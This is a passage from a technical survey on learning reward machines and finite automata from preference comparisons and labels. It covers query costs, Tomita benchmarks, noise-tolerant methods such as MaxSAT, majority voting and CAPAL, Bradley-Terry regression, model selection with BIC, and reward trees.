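The coffee task shows a weakness in the loss. Suppose the candidates are the correct automaton and one that accepts every word ending in o. A label for the word o will eliminate one of them. Comparing o with the empty word may eliminate neither, because the correct automaton rejects both words and is consistent with either order. If a label costs 4 and a comparison 1, the label's loss is 4/4 × 1/2 = 0.5, and the comparison's worst-case loss is 1/4 × 1 = 0.25. The pessimistic expert therefore ranks the comparison above the label, even though the comparison may eliminate neither candidate.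 A fairer measure would be the cost per candidate eliminated.

### Results on small automata

In their main experiment on automata, Shah and colleagues used a robot that must dry off on a brown tile after visiting water and before recharging. They gave the learner in advance the rules that the robot must avoid lava and reach a charger. A program answered the learner's queries using a random order that never ranked a rejected trajectory above an accepted one and left about a tenth of pairs incomparable. As the penalty for requesting a label doubled, the learner needed about 2.03 extra comparisons for each label it avoided. In a second experiment, on learning a driver's preferred waiting time and distance from other cars, it needed about 2.4.

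For the robot task, a version of L* needed 11 membership queries and 2 equivalence queries, not counting those the robot could answer from information it already had. Shah and colleagues' learner used the same number of equivalence queries and needed fewer than 11 labels once the penalty for a label was four times that for a comparison, but it used more queries overall.

They also tested the seven Tomita languages, a common benchmark of small automata. The next table shows averages over 20 runs when a label costs 8 and a comparison costs 1. "Labels only" is the same learner without comparisons, and the last two columns are calculated from the averages.

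| Language | Labels only | Labels, mixed | Comparisons, mixed | Cost, labels only | Cost, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 28.8 | 27.8 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 56.0 | 36.1 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 15.9 | 58.4 | 37.5 |
| 4 | 16.6 | 6.8 | 84.3 | 132.8 | 138.7 |
| 5 | 11.4 | 4.2 | 9.1 | 91.2 | 42.7 |
| 6 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 4.1 | 53.6 | 47.3 |
| 7 | 18.7 | 12.2 | 78.7 | 149.6 | 176.3 |

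Language 5 is the clearest success, because 9.1 comparisons replaced 7.2 labels and more than halved the cost. On language 4, the learner saved 9.8 labels but asked 84.3 comparisons, so asking only for labels would have cost less. This was also true on language 7. These two languages needed the most labels to begin with, so comparisons did not reduce the cost where a reduction would have mattered most. When a comparison costs as much as a label, using both cost more than using labels alone on all seven languages.

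For these tests, Shah and colleagues designed a preference order that rewards progress. For example, the teacher prefers whichever of two rejected words takes longer to reach a state from which no continuation can succeed. Such an order can be very informative, as the secret word example showed, but the learner cannot use the information about progress because its SAT constraints require only that a rejected word never rank above an accepted one. A learner that modelled how the teacher ranks rejected words might need far fewer comparisons.

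Shah and colleagues then varied the size of language 4, which excludes any word with more than a certain number of consecutive zeros. The averages below are over ten runs.

| States | Labels, equal costs | Comparisons, equal costs | Labels, label costs 8 | Comparisons, label costs 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.3 | 3.1 | 5.1 | 34.1 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 10.5 | 6.8 | 84.3 |
| 5 | 23.3 | 14.3 | 17.9 | 147.2 |
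| 6 | 32.4 | 34.6 | 23.6 | 218.6 |

With the label cost set to 8, doubling the number of states from three to six multiplied the number of comparisons by more than six. With six states, raising the label cost from 1 to 8 saved 8.8 labels but added 184 comparisons. That is about 21 comparisons for each label saved, a poor trade when a label costs only eight times as much as a comparison.

The difficulty depends on more than the number of states. Shah and colleagues also tested automata that read a single symbol and check whether the length of a word is a multiple of k. With 40 states and a label cost of 8, the learner needed only 11.3 labels and 31.4 comparisons on average. But it also made 22.6 equivalence queries, and Shah and colleagues say the counterexamples were highly informative. A person teaching the same task would have to find those counterexamples without a copy of the target automaton.

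## Inconsistent answers

The exact methods assume that every answer is correct, but a person who compares hundreds of trajectories will make mistakes. Some mistakes contradict other comparisons. If the teacher prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking fits all three answers. Ties can also cause a contradiction, as when the teacher ranks A equal to B and B equal to C but prefers A to C. Other mistakes contradict labels, as when the teacher accepts x and rejects y but prefers y to x. The rest are wrong but contradict nothing the learner has recorded, so some automaton fits them.

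Only a minority of errors produce cycles. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, and the teacher gets each of the three pairs wrong independently with probability η. If the teacher reverses only A and B, the answers still give a consistent order, B, A, C. A cycle arises only if the teacher reverses A and C alone, or reverses both other pairs but gets A and C right. The probability of a cycle is therefore η(1 − η)² + η²(1 − η) = η(1 − η). With η = 10%, about 27% of triples contain a mistake, but only 9% form a cycle. A learner that infers the third answer from the other two finds no cycles.

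Under the final-output and return rules, no outputs or rewards satisfy a cycle. Under the membership-respecting rule, a SAT solver still finds a solution, but the automaton must accept all three words or reject all three, as if they were tied. Shah and colleagues note that one pass over a graph of the answers can find cycles directly.

### What one false "equal" does

REMAP's example target outputs 1 for any number of a's followed by one b, and 0 for every other word. The algorithm starts by sorting ε, a and b. Suppose it compares a and b with ε, and the teacher wrongly calls b and ε equal. All three words then share the variable x, and the hypothesis has one state. If the solver sets x = 0, the teacher returns b with its true output of 1, and REMAP records x = 1. As long as the teacher also calls new words equal to ε, the next hypothesis outputs 1 everywhere. The teacher then returns ε with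 output 0, and no value of x satisfies both constraints.

By then the cause is hard to trace. Hsiung and colleagues keep one variable per group, so the contradiction concerns x, not the answer that put b in the group. A false strict preference instead splits a group. If the teacher preferred a to ε, there would be three levels but only two possible outputs, and the solver would fail at once. If more outputs were possible, the extra level could become an extra state.

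In Rahmani and Fu's state-merging example, words with an even number of a's and an even number of b's are incomparable to words with an odd number of each. A single false "indifferent" answer for bb and ba makes the algorithm join the two groups and return two states instead of four. Correct "incomparable" answers for other pairs from these groups don't reveal the mistake, because the algorithm doesn't use them to form or order groups.

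In SAT synthesis, one wrong answer can double the size of the smallest automaton that fits the answers. Consider a task that accepts every word with at least one office visit, which needs only two states. Suppose the teacher correctly rejects ε and c, correctly accepts o, oo and co, but wrongly calls coo equal to ε, so the automaton must reject coo. Then o and co must lead to different states, because adding o to each gives oo, which is accepted, and coo, which is rejected. ε and c must also lead to different states, because adding oo to each gives the same two words. Since ε and c are rejected while o and co are accepted, the smallest automaton that fits has four states.

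If the learner also had the correct label for coo, no automaton of any size would fit, and a program that adds a state after every failure would never stop. The learner can check for this in advance. It starts with the accepted words, marks as accepted every word that the teacher ranks equal to or above any of them, and repeats this for the newly marked words. If it reaches a rejected word, the answers are contradictory. Otherwise, a large enough automaton exists.

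### Unsatisfiable cores

When a SAT solver finds no solution, it can return an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the constraints that cannot all be satisfied together. Shah and colleagues use the core to find the answers that conflict. They propose either alerting the teacher, who can correct those answers, or dropping the answers before learning resumes. In their experiments, the program drops them.

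A core does not identify which answer is wrong. If the teacher accepts co, rejects ε and prefers ε to co, all three answers belong to the core. If only one is wrong, dropping all three loses two correct answers, whereas asking again takes three more queries but may save both. A core also exists whenever the automaton has too few states, even if every answer is right. The learner should therefore drop answers only after checking that more states would not help.

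Shah and colleagues tested the method on Tomita language 6, a three-state benchmark that accepts binary words in which the numbers of 0s and 1s differ by a multiple of three. They made a growing share of the answers wrong. Learning the correct automaton took more queries as the error rate rose, because the program dropped more answers and had to gather the information again. The learner can therefore recover from some errors on a very small automaton, but the test doesn't show how the number of queries grows with more states.

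The method detects an error only when it causes a contradiction. Some of the errors it misses are harmless. A false "incomparable" adds no clauses, so it only wastes a query, and a wrong preference between two accepted words implies nothing false about their labels. The false tie between coo and ε is harmful, and the learner can't detect it until it receives evidence about coo. Even then, the core contains both the false tie and the correct new label that exposed it, so dropping both discards correct evidence.

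To catch such errors, Shah and colleagues suggest a final test with redundant queries drawn from a chosen distribution, which gives a PAC guarantee. But the test must itself be reliable, because a teacher who misjudges coo the same way during the test will confirm the wrong automaton.

### Minimising violated answers with MaxSAT

Instead of discarding a whole core, a learner can look for the automaton that violates as few answers as possible. A MaxSAT solver satisfies all "hard" clauses and minimises the total weight of the "soft" clauses it breaks. Let vᵢ be 1 if the automaton violates answer i and 0 otherwise, and let wᵢ be the weight of that answer. For a fixed number of states k, the objective is

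V(k) = min Σ wᵢvᵢ.

The rules that make the automaton deterministic remain hard constraints. For each comparison, the learner adds vᵢ to all k² clauses, so setting vᵢ to 1 makes the learner ignore the whole answer, at a penalty of wᵢ. If the learner roughly knows the error rate ηᵢ for each type of answer, a natural weight is ln((1 − ηᵢ)/ηᵢ). This gives 2.2 for an error rate of 10% and 4.6 for 1%, so one of the more reliable answers weighs slightly more than two of the less reliable ones.

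Adding states can reduce the number of violations but never increase it, so the learner still needs a rule for when to stop. With every weight set to 1, the task that accepts any office visit gives the following values.

| States | Fewest violated answers | Answers violated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | the labels of ε and c |
| 2 | 1 | the false tie between coo and ε |
| 3 | 1 | one of the six answers |
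| 4 | 0 | none |

One option is to minimise V(k) + λk, where λ is a penalty for each state. In this example, any λ between 0.5 and 1 gives the correct two-state automaton. A smaller penalty gives a four-state automaton that reproduces the mistake, and a larger one gives a one-state automaton that accepts everything. The right λ depends on the teacher's error rate and the task's complexity, which are usually unknown. Another option is to set aside some comparisons and choose the number of states whose automaton predicts them best.

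The learner cannot distinguish a mistake from a rare but genuine exception at any value of λ. If a second office visit after coffee really spoiled the task, the data would be identical, but four states would be correct. Asking about coo again is more informative than adjusting the penalty.

None of the four main papers on learning automata from comparisons minimises violated answers in this way. QUINTIC's MaxSMT solver treats the teacher's answers as hard constraints.

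### Repeating comparisons

Another remedy is to ask each comparison n times and take the majority answer. Suppose each repeat is wrong with probability η < ½, independently of the others. The majority can be wrong only if at least half the repeats are, which exceeds the expected share by ½ − η. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of this by

e^(−2n(½ − η)²).

If the learner needs N comparisons, the probability that any majority is wrong is at most N times this bound. To keep it below δ, the learner needs

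n ≥ ln(N/δ) / (2(½ − η)²).

REMAP needs 1,460 comparisons to fill a table of 1,000 words. With a 10% error rate and 95% overall confidence, the numerator is ln(1,460/0.05) ≈ 10.28 and the denominator is 0.32, so each comparison must be asked 33 times, for about 48,000 answers in total. The number of times rises to 58 at a 20% error rate, 129 at 30% and 515 at 40%.

Hoeffding's bound gives more repeats than necessary. An exact binomial calculation shows that 15 are enough at a 10% error rate. The learner can also stop as soon as eight answers agree, because the remaining repeats cannot change the majority. That takes about nine repeats per comparison on average, or roughly 13,000 answers in total, which is still far too many for one person.

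A person's repeated answers about the same pair are also not independent. Someone who remembers the pair is likely to repeat their earlier answer, and someone who has misunderstood the task or overlooks the same detail again will repeat the mistake. Asking several people avoids the memory problem, but they may share the misunderstanding.

In *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query*, Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez (2026) call an error persistent if the wrong answer to a query is more likely than the right one. If such a query is repeated, the majority answer becomes more likely to be wrong as the number of repeats grows. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, whether various binary numbers were divisible by three, asking about each number 30 times. For several numbers, fewer than half the answers were correct.

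None of the four main papers measures how often people contradict themselves when comparing trajectories. Shah and colleagues cite three studies in favour of comparisons, but only one concerns robot rewards. The other two concern medical images and measurement in developmental research. The 10% used above is therefore only an illustration.

Showing people the same pairs twice would help estimate their error rate, η. If every answer names a winner and errors are independent, two answers to the same pair differ with probability 2η(1 − η), so a person who changed 18% of their answers would have an error rate of 10%. But this method misses errors that persist across showings, so the estimate would usually be too low. Asking about all three pairs among three trajectories could expose some of these errors as cycles.

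### Noise-tolerant learning from labels

Most work on automaton learning with unreliable answers uses labels or outputs instead of comparisons. When an L*-style learner finds a contradiction, it normally has to rebuild its table and repeat many queries. Ferreira, Henry and colleagues (2023), in *Conflict-Aware Active Automata Learning*, avoid repeating queries by storing the observations in a tree outside the learner. If a new observation conflicts with an old one, the program updates the tree and restarts the learner, which rebuilds its hypothesis from the stored observations.

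They tested this on 36 Mealy machines taken from real systems, with 4 to 66 states, replacing individual input or output symbols at random. Both their method and the standard one repeated each test at least 5 to 20 times, depending on the setting, until 80% of the results agreed or the repeats reached a limit. The revisable tree raised the overall success rate from 79.5% to 95.5%, largely because it worked with fewer repeats. The noise level is uncertain because the text gives a maximum probability of 0.1 per symbol but the charts label it 0.1%.

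REMAP would also benefit from separate storage. If it kept every original comparison, it could withdraw a false tie, recompute the groups and rebuild the table without repeating every query. Deciding which answer to withdraw would be harder. In their experiments, Ferreira and colleagues replaced the older of two conflicting observations with the newer, and they also describe a version that keeps the more frequent one. In a cycle of three answers, each answer concerns a different pair, so neither rule has much justification.

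Permanent label errors can do damage out of proportion to their number. In *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L∗ Algorithm in Presence of Noise*, Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues (2024) generated fifty random DFAs, permanently flipped a small share of the labels, and ran a variant of L* for up to 250 rounds.

| Labels flipped | Words the learned automaton classified wrongly |
|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% |
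| 0.5% | 4.4% |
| 0.25% | 0.33% |
| 0.15% | 0.027% |
| 0.1% | 0.006% |

When fewer than about 0.25% of the labels were wrong, learning removed most of the noise. Above that level, the learned automaton was less accurate than the noisy labels, and it also grew to fit the errors. In a further experiment with 1% of the labels wrong, the learned automata averaged 183 states, while the true ones had 20 to 60. Ye and colleagues returned the smallest earlier hypothesis that was almost equivalent to the final one, which reduced the size by about a third at low noise levels but barely helped at 1%.

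Systematic errors were worse than random ones. When Ye and colleagues made the device accept extra words based on a running count of the symbols, the learned automaton was usually closer to the faulty device than to the true DFA, however small the fault. A person who favours shorter trajectories regardless of the task would also make systematic errors, and a learner would probably build that bias into the reward machine.

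CAPAL, the algorithm by Chen and colleagues, is designed for persistent errors. To decide whether two prefixes lead to different states, it appends many suffixes to both and counts how often the labels differ, rather than relying on a single label. If the prefixes lead to the same state and a share η of labels is wrong, the expected disagreement is 2η(1 − η), or 18% for η = 10%. CAPAL treats the states as equal if the observed disagreement is at most this value plus a tolerance of up to √(ln(2/α)/(2m)), where m is the number of suffixes and α sets the confidence level. With 100 suffixes and α = 0.05, the tolerance is about 14 percentage points.

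States that differ on only a few suffixes wrongly pass this test. In the coffee task, "just delivered" and "finished" have different outputs for the empty suffix but agree on all others. CAPAL needs correct counterexamples to separate such states, and its proof assumes that an equivalence query always returns one when the hypothesis is wrong. When Chen and colleagues let the query miss counterexamples with a probability of up to 10%, accuracy typically stayed between 80% and 95%.

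In the main tests of CAPAL, GPT-4o answered membership queries about DFAs with 2 to 50 states. When it answered directly, it was wrong 15.6% of the time, and CAPAL learned 25% of the automata exactly, compared with 7% for L*. When it wrote a program to answer the queries, the error rate fell to 1.3%, and CAPAL learned 93% of the automata exactly, compared with 68% for L*. Even a low error rate therefore made L* fail on almost a third of the automata. *CEDAR* (2026) applies CAPAL to robot skills and gets counterexamples by running the hypothesis automaton. A run becomes a counterexample if the automaton reaches an accepting state but the robot has not achieved its goal.

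The same-state test could work well with comparisons under the final-output rule. The learner would append each suffix to both prefixes and ask the teacher to compare the two words. If the prefixes lead to the same state, every pair should tie, so the expected disagreement is η, or 10% instead of 18%. Each suffix also takes one comparison instead of two labels. The test fails under the return rule because words that end in the same state can have different returns.

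### Stochastic reward machines

Noisy rewards cause the same problem as noisy labels. Corazza and colleagues use a mining task in which an agent finds equipment, collects ore and sells it at a market. Because prices vary, a delivery of gold earns between 0.8 and 1.2 and a delivery of platinum between 0.9 and 1.3. If the agent repeats a word and receives a different reward, no ordinary reward machine can reproduce both results. If it never repeats a word, a machine may fit all the data, but it needs extra states to reproduce chance differences in price.

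A stochastic reward machine gives each transition a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single value. Corazza and colleagues assume that the learner knows a limit ε on how far a reward can fall from its average, which is 0.2 for the ore. Their solver looks for the smallest machine in which every observed reward r satisfies

|r − o| ≤ ε,

where o is the average reward of the transition. The learner then refines the averages from all the rewards it has seen. This works only if different averages are far enough apart for the noise not to hide the difference.

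In ten runs on the mining task, the method reached an optimal policy sooner than a baseline that replayed each surprising trajectory 20 times and averaged the rewards. Xu and colleagues' exact method timed out while trying larger and larger machines. On a farming task, the baseline needed only five samples, but it still got stuck because the agent rarely saw the same trajectory again. Without noise, all three methods performed equally well on both tasks, so tolerating noise did not visibly hurt performance.

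Comparisons avoid the baseline's difficulty with replaying because a person can watch a recorded pair of trajectories as often as necessary. The tolerance is harder to transfer. Under the return rule, replacing G(x) ≥ G(y) + 1 with G(x) ≥ G(y) − ε would allow for mistakes between trajectories of similar value, but a machine whose rewards are all zero would then satisfy every comparison. The learner would first have to fix the scale, for example by requiring one trajectory that is clearly better than another to have a return at least 1 higher. It would also need an estimate of how close two returns must be before a person starts to confuse them.

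## Fitting structure and rewards to probabilistic preferences

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons from 1952, has a parameter for how easily a person confuses two returns. It treats each answer as random, with a probability that depends on the gap between the returns:

P(teacher prefers w to v) = σ(β(R(w) − R(v))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

R(w) is the return of w, and β measures how reliably the teacher follows the returns. At β = 0 every answer is a coin flip, and as β grows the model approaches the exact return rule. With β = 1, the teacher picks the better word 73% of the time when the returns differ by 1 and 95% of the time when they differ by 3. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the original form, in which each item has a positive strength and wins with probability equal to its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths.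 Setting the strength of w to e^(βR(w)) gives the formula above.

A surprising answer now lowers the likelihood instead of making the problem unsolvable. If β times the gap is 5, the wrong answer has probability 0.7% and reduces the log-likelihood by about 5. Even a cycle of three preferences has a best fit, in which all three returns are equal.

### Transition counts and logistic regression

Fixing the automaton's transitions determines which of them each word uses. Let φ(w) be the vector that counts how often w uses each transition, and let r be the vector of rewards. The undiscounted return is φ(w) · r. In the three-state coffee machine, with states u0 (no coffee), u1 (has coffee) and u2 (delivered), the counts are as follows.

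| Transition | φ(co) | φ(oc) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| c in u0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| o in u0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| c in u1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o in u1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| c in u2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o in u2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gap between the returns, r(u1, o) − r(u0, o), is 1 under the true rewards. With β = 2, the teacher prefers co with probability σ(2), or about 0.88. If the teacher chooses co eight times out of ten, the likelihood of that sequence of answers is 0.88⁸ × 0.12² ≈ 0.005. The likelihood is highest, at about 0.0067, when the predicted probability is 0.8, which requires β times the gap to be ln 4, or about 1.39.

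With discounting, a transition used at step t adds γᵗ⁻¹ to its entry instead of 1. Under the final-output rule, φ(w) has a single 1, in the entry for the state where w ends. The rest of the method is unchanged.

For comparison i, let xᵢ be the counts of the preferred word minus those of the other word, and let θ = βr. The learner minimises

Σ ln(1 + e^(−θ · xᵢ)).

This is logistic regression without an intercept. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes training Bradley–Terry reward models in general as logistic regression on reward differences. With a neural network, those differences depend nonlinearly on the weights, and training can stop at a poor solution. Here the differences are linear in the rewards, so the problem is convex and every local minimum is global.

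Since β and r appear only as a product, the learner must set the scale by convention. For example, *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) scales a programmed teacher's rewards so that the average preference probability is 0.9.

The teacher's inconsistency can provide information about reward sizes that exact answers cannot. In the earlier example where the agent can earn a reward for mail and a larger one for coffee, each only once, exact comparisons of returns could not distinguish rewards of 1 and 2 from rewards of 1 and 5. Under Bradley–Terry with β = 1, the teacher prefers mail to nothing 73% of the time in both cases, but prefers coffee to mail 73% of the time in the first case and 98% in the second. Inferring reward sizes this way relies on the model being right about how errors shrink as the gap between returns grows. *From Approximation to Emergence*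 advises against reading a fitted score as an absolute utility and recommends testing the model on held-out comparisons.

### Perfectly separable answers and ties

Suppose the only answer so far is that co is better than oc. A reward gap of 1 between them gives this answer a probability of 0.73, a gap of 5 gives 0.993, and a gap of 10 gives 0.99995. The likelihood keeps rising as the gap grows, so no finite rewards fit best. The same happens whenever some choice of rewards ranks every compared pair correctly, which is the case when the teacher is an error-free program and the automaton is right.

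A prior solves the problem by making very large rewards improbable. A Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance s² adds ‖θ‖²/(2s²) to the loss, which stays convex and gains a unique minimum. With s = 1, the single answer about co and oc yields a reward of 0.34 for going to the office with coffee and −0.34 for going without it. The comparison alone does not show whether the teacher likes the first or dislikes the second, so the prior splits the difference in reward equally between them. Comparing o with the empty word ε would help settle this.

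If the teacher may answer "equal", the simplest approach is to count each tie as half a win for each word, which pulls the two returns together. Roger Davidson's 1970 extension gives ties their own probability. If D = β(R(w) − R(v)), the answers "w", "v" and "equal" have probabilities proportional to e^(D/2), e^(−D/2) and ν, and the learner fits ν to the data. With ν = 2, the teacher calls two words equal half the time when their returns are the same and 21% of the time when D = 4. Fitting the rewards and ln ν together is still a convex problem.

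None of these models can represent the answer "incomparable", because they assign each word a single number. In the garden task, the learner would have to discard those answers, and the fitted rewards would still rank the two incomparable outcomes.

### Rewards for a given machine

Some existing systems fit only the rewards and take the transitions as given. The closest to the regression above is *RLAF*, in which a known automaton ranks trajectories, for example by how many subgoals they complete in order. The learned reward depends on the environment state, the automaton state and the action. Instead of the Bradley–Terry likelihood, the system minimises

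max(0, m − (R(preferred) − R(other))),

summed over the pairs. The loss is zero once the preferred trajectory leads by the margin m, so perfectly separable answers do not drive the rewards to infinity.

*A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Zhou and Li, 2022) learns from demonstrations instead. An engineer writes a machine whose transitions can test conditions such as how many doors the agent has opened, but leaves the rewards blank. The system trains a neural network to distinguish the expert's trajectories from the agent's, then fits a distribution over the missing rewards so that the machine's rewards match the network's. On three grid tasks with keys and locked doors, ten demonstrations were enough to train successful agents, and in further tests one was.

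On two of those tasks, however, the method failed unless the engineer also constrained the blanks. Specifying which rewards should be positive or negative was sufficient. So even with a correct structure, demonstrations may not be enough to find useful rewards.

### Searching for the transitions

Choosing the transitions is a discrete problem, so convexity no longer helps. With k states and |Σ| symbols, there are k^(k|Σ|) possible transition tables. Three states and two symbols give 729 tables, so a learner could run a regression for each and keep the best. Four states and eight symbols give about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, which is too many to try.

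A learner can instead search by changing a few transitions at a time, refitting the rewards and comparing the new score with the old. If it accepts only improvements, it may get stuck at a machine that no small change improves. Simulated annealing therefore accepts a worse machine with probability e^(−Δ/T), where Δ is the drop in score and T is a "temperature" that the program gradually lowers.

Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, use simulated annealing to infer reward machines from demonstrations. They assume the expert chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(αQ), where Q is the best expected return after that action. They give the learner the number of states and the list of possible rewards, and it searches over transitions and rewards together.

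Changing one entry at a time didn't work, because getting from a poor machine to a better one often required several changes at once. Topper and colleagues therefore change each entry with a probability that starts at one half and falls until each step changes only one or two entries on average. Their prior favours simple machines, giving each transition a 3/5 chance of staying in the same state and a 3/4 chance of giving zero reward. They ran each search three times and kept the best machine.

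| Task | States | Demonstrations | Machines tried per run | Expert's average reward | Agent's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge without being wet | 3 | 1,000 of 25 steps | 2,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Deliver coffee | 3 | 100 of 100 steps | 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Deliver weak or strong coffee | 4 | 300 of 100 steps | 10,000 | 1.37 | 2.0 |

The agent could outperform the expert because the expert's actions were partly random. But the inferred machine was exactly right only for the simple coffee task. In the recharging task, it wrongly rewarded recharging while wet, which the expert rarely did. In the task with two coffees, it had one wrong transition, for touching a decoration while carrying strong coffee. Neither error affected the agent's best route, so neither could be detected from the agent's reward.

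The same search should take less computation with comparisons. Topper and colleagues have to compute an optimal policy for every candidate machine to obtain Q, whereas a comparison-based learner only has to run the words through the machine and fit a regression. No work published up to October 2026 appears to do this, or to fit a reward machine's transitions and rewards jointly to probabilistic comparisons in any other way.

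Recent Bradley–Terry methods fit other kinds of reward. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) uses a reward that depends only on the current state and action. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) clusters the data, then fits a linear reward over the clusters using comparisons between expert trajectories and worse ones. Fitting this reward resembles regression on transition counts, but the method has no automaton.

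### Bayesian sampling and differentiable automata

Annealing returns one machine, even if several are almost equally probable. Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling makes similar random changes without lowering the temperature, and over time it visits each machine in proportion to its posterior probability. Topper and colleagues decided against sampling because it is unclear what the average of several machines would be. But the learner could average the machines' predictions and query trajectory pairs for which those predictions differ. In *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, Murjani and Patel (2026) found no earlier work that combined priors over automaton structure with choosing queries by expected information.

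Sampling is harder when the number of states is unknown, because adding a state also adds transitions and rewards. Topper and colleagues suggest reversible-jump sampling, which allows the number of parameters to change, but they leave it to future work.

Another approach makes the transitions continuous so that gradient descent can fit them. Each symbol a has a matrix Mₐ, whose entry (i, j) is the probability of moving from state i to state j. If the row vector p holds the probability of being in each state, then reading a changes p to pMₐ and gives an expected reward of Σᵢ pᵢ r(i, a). The expected return is a smooth function of the matrices and rewards, so the learner can use it in the Bradley–Terry likelihood and fit the matrices and rewards together. After training, the learner keeps only the most probable transition in each row.

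This avoids a separate regression for every candidate, but the combined problem isn't convex. The final rounding can also make the fit worse. If c leads from u0 to u1 with probability 0.5 and a delivery from u1 gives a reward of 2, the expected return of co is 1, but rounding changes it to either 2 or 0.

### Penalising extra states

Adding states never lowers the maximum likelihood, so the learner needs a penalty for extra states, as it did when minimising violated answers. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion,

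BIC = d ln N − 2 ln L̂,

where d is the number of fitted rewards, N is the number of comparisons and L̂ is the maximum likelihood. A machine with k states has d = k|Σ| rewards, and the learner chooses the k with the lowest BIC.

The coffee task shows how much data this can take. The earlier discussion of exact returns used five comparisons that together rule out every two-state machine: c with ε, o with ε, co with ε, coo with co, and coco with co. Suppose the teacher must always name a winner, chooses at random between words of equal return, and prefers co to ε 80% of the time. If the learner asks about each pair ten times and the answers match these rates exactly, the best machines of each size score as follows.

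| States | Fitted rewards | Maximum log-likelihood | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −33.98 | 75.8 |
| 2 | 4 | −33.43 | 82.5 |
| 3 | 6 | −32.73 | 88.9 |

BIC selects the one-state machine, because the other two fit only slightly better. At the same rates, the three-state machine has the lowest BIC only after about 500 comparisons. If the teacher prefers co to ε 99% of the time, about 100 are enough.

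BIC is only a rough guide here. It approximates a full Bayesian comparison when there is plenty of data, and it penalizes the number of reward parameters but not the choice among possible transition tables. A stricter penalty would add 2k|Σ| ln k, which is twice the logarithm of the number of tables.

### How rewards can hide a wrong structure

The differences in likelihood are small because fitting the rewards can partly compensate for a wrong structure. With β = 1, one of the best two-state machines in this example gives 0.42 for every coffee before the first office visit, 0.42 for that visit, and nothing afterwards. It predicts that the teacher will prefer co to ε 70% of the time instead of 80%, and c to ε 60% of the time instead of 50%. Ten answers per pair are too few to distinguish these rates reliably. But an agent trained on this machine would keep going back for more coffee.

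If the learner never compares c with ε, then even with unlimited data it can't distinguish the true machine from a two-state machine that puts the whole reward on fetching coffee. Both machines predict the answers to the other four comparisons equally well.

Murjani and Patel prove a general result of this kind for automata that control what an agent observes. If two candidates assign the same probability to everything a fixed policy can produce, their posterior odds stay equal to their prior odds, however much data arrives. In the coffee example, a prior that favours fewer states would therefore lead to a posterior that always favours the wrong machine.

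Visiting every state does not prevent this. In one of Murjani and Patel's examples, an agent sees a cue and can then wait or run down a corridor. One model stores the cue and shows it again when the agent runs, while the other shows something random. If the agent always waits, it visits both states that the first model uses to store the cue, but the data fit both models equally well.

Their algorithm, PEC, runs the two candidates side by side, as in the equivalence test for REMAP, and looks for a reachable pair of states and an available action for which the predictions differ. If it finds such a pair and action, they provide the missing experiment. PEC agreed with a brute-force check on all 3,700 pairs of models they tested.

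The idea also applies to comparisons of returns. If a word w leads two candidate machines to states with different rewards for a symbol a, they predict different answers when the teacher compares w with wa. In the coffee example, the search would stop immediately with w = ε and a = c, which gives the missing comparison. But the search needs two specific candidates, so a learner that has never considered the true machine could still miss the error.

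### Reward trees

A decision tree is easier to search for than an automaton, but it has no memory. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) learns a tree whose leaves are regions of states and actions, each with its own reward. A trajectory's return is the number of steps it spends in each region times that region's reward, summed over regions, so the leaves take the place of the transitions in the regression above.

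Bewley and Lecue use Thurstone's model, which replaces the logistic function with the cumulative normal distribution. They let people express degrees of preference but keep the stated probabilities away from 0 and 1, since those would imply infinite differences in value. Because fitting the tree and its rewards together is intractable, they proceed in stages:

1. They estimate the value of each whole trajectory from the comparisons by least squares.
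2. They divide that value equally among the trajectory's steps.
3. They split regions, one at a time, wherever a split most reduces the squared error.
4. They prune the tree and keep the size that minimises the preference loss plus αm, where m is the number of leaves and α is a chosen penalty.

The method learned useful rewards on four control tasks with about 600 comparisons from a programmed teacher. In a maze with food and lava, the penalised loss was lowest for a tree with nine leaves, and the rewards at those leaves roughly followed the layout of the maze.

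When Bewley and Lecue used comparisons from 62 people instead, the tree for the same maze gave a high reward to the entire upper third. Agents learned to get through most of the maze but had no incentive to go on to the food. Bewley and Lecue attribute this to causal confusion: most recorded trajectories that reached the upper third also reached the food, so dividing the value equally among the steps credited both the upper third and the food.

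Regression on transition counts doesn't divide the value equally, so it can separate the value of fetching coffee from the value of delivering it if the data include a comparison such as co with c. But if every trajectory that fetches coffee also delivers it exactly once, the two counts are always equal, and only the prior determines how the learner divides the reward between them.

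## Evidence on larger tasks and human teachers

In the four main papers on learning automata from comparisons, programs rather than people answered every query, and most of the automata were small. Bewley and Lecue had 62 people compare maze trajectories, but used the comparisons to fit a decision tree, not an automaton.

| Method | Tasks | Symbols | States | Teacher | Needed besides comparisons |
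|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Robot on coloured tiles, Tomita languages, length counters | Tile colours; 2; 1 | Up to 6 in the two-symbol scaling test, up to 40 with one symbol | Program | Accept/reject labels and counterexamples |
| REMAP, by Hsiung and colleagues | 14 OfficeWorld and CraftWorld tasks | Every combination of the task's events | 3 to 14 in a further test on classes | Program | Counterexamples with their correct output |
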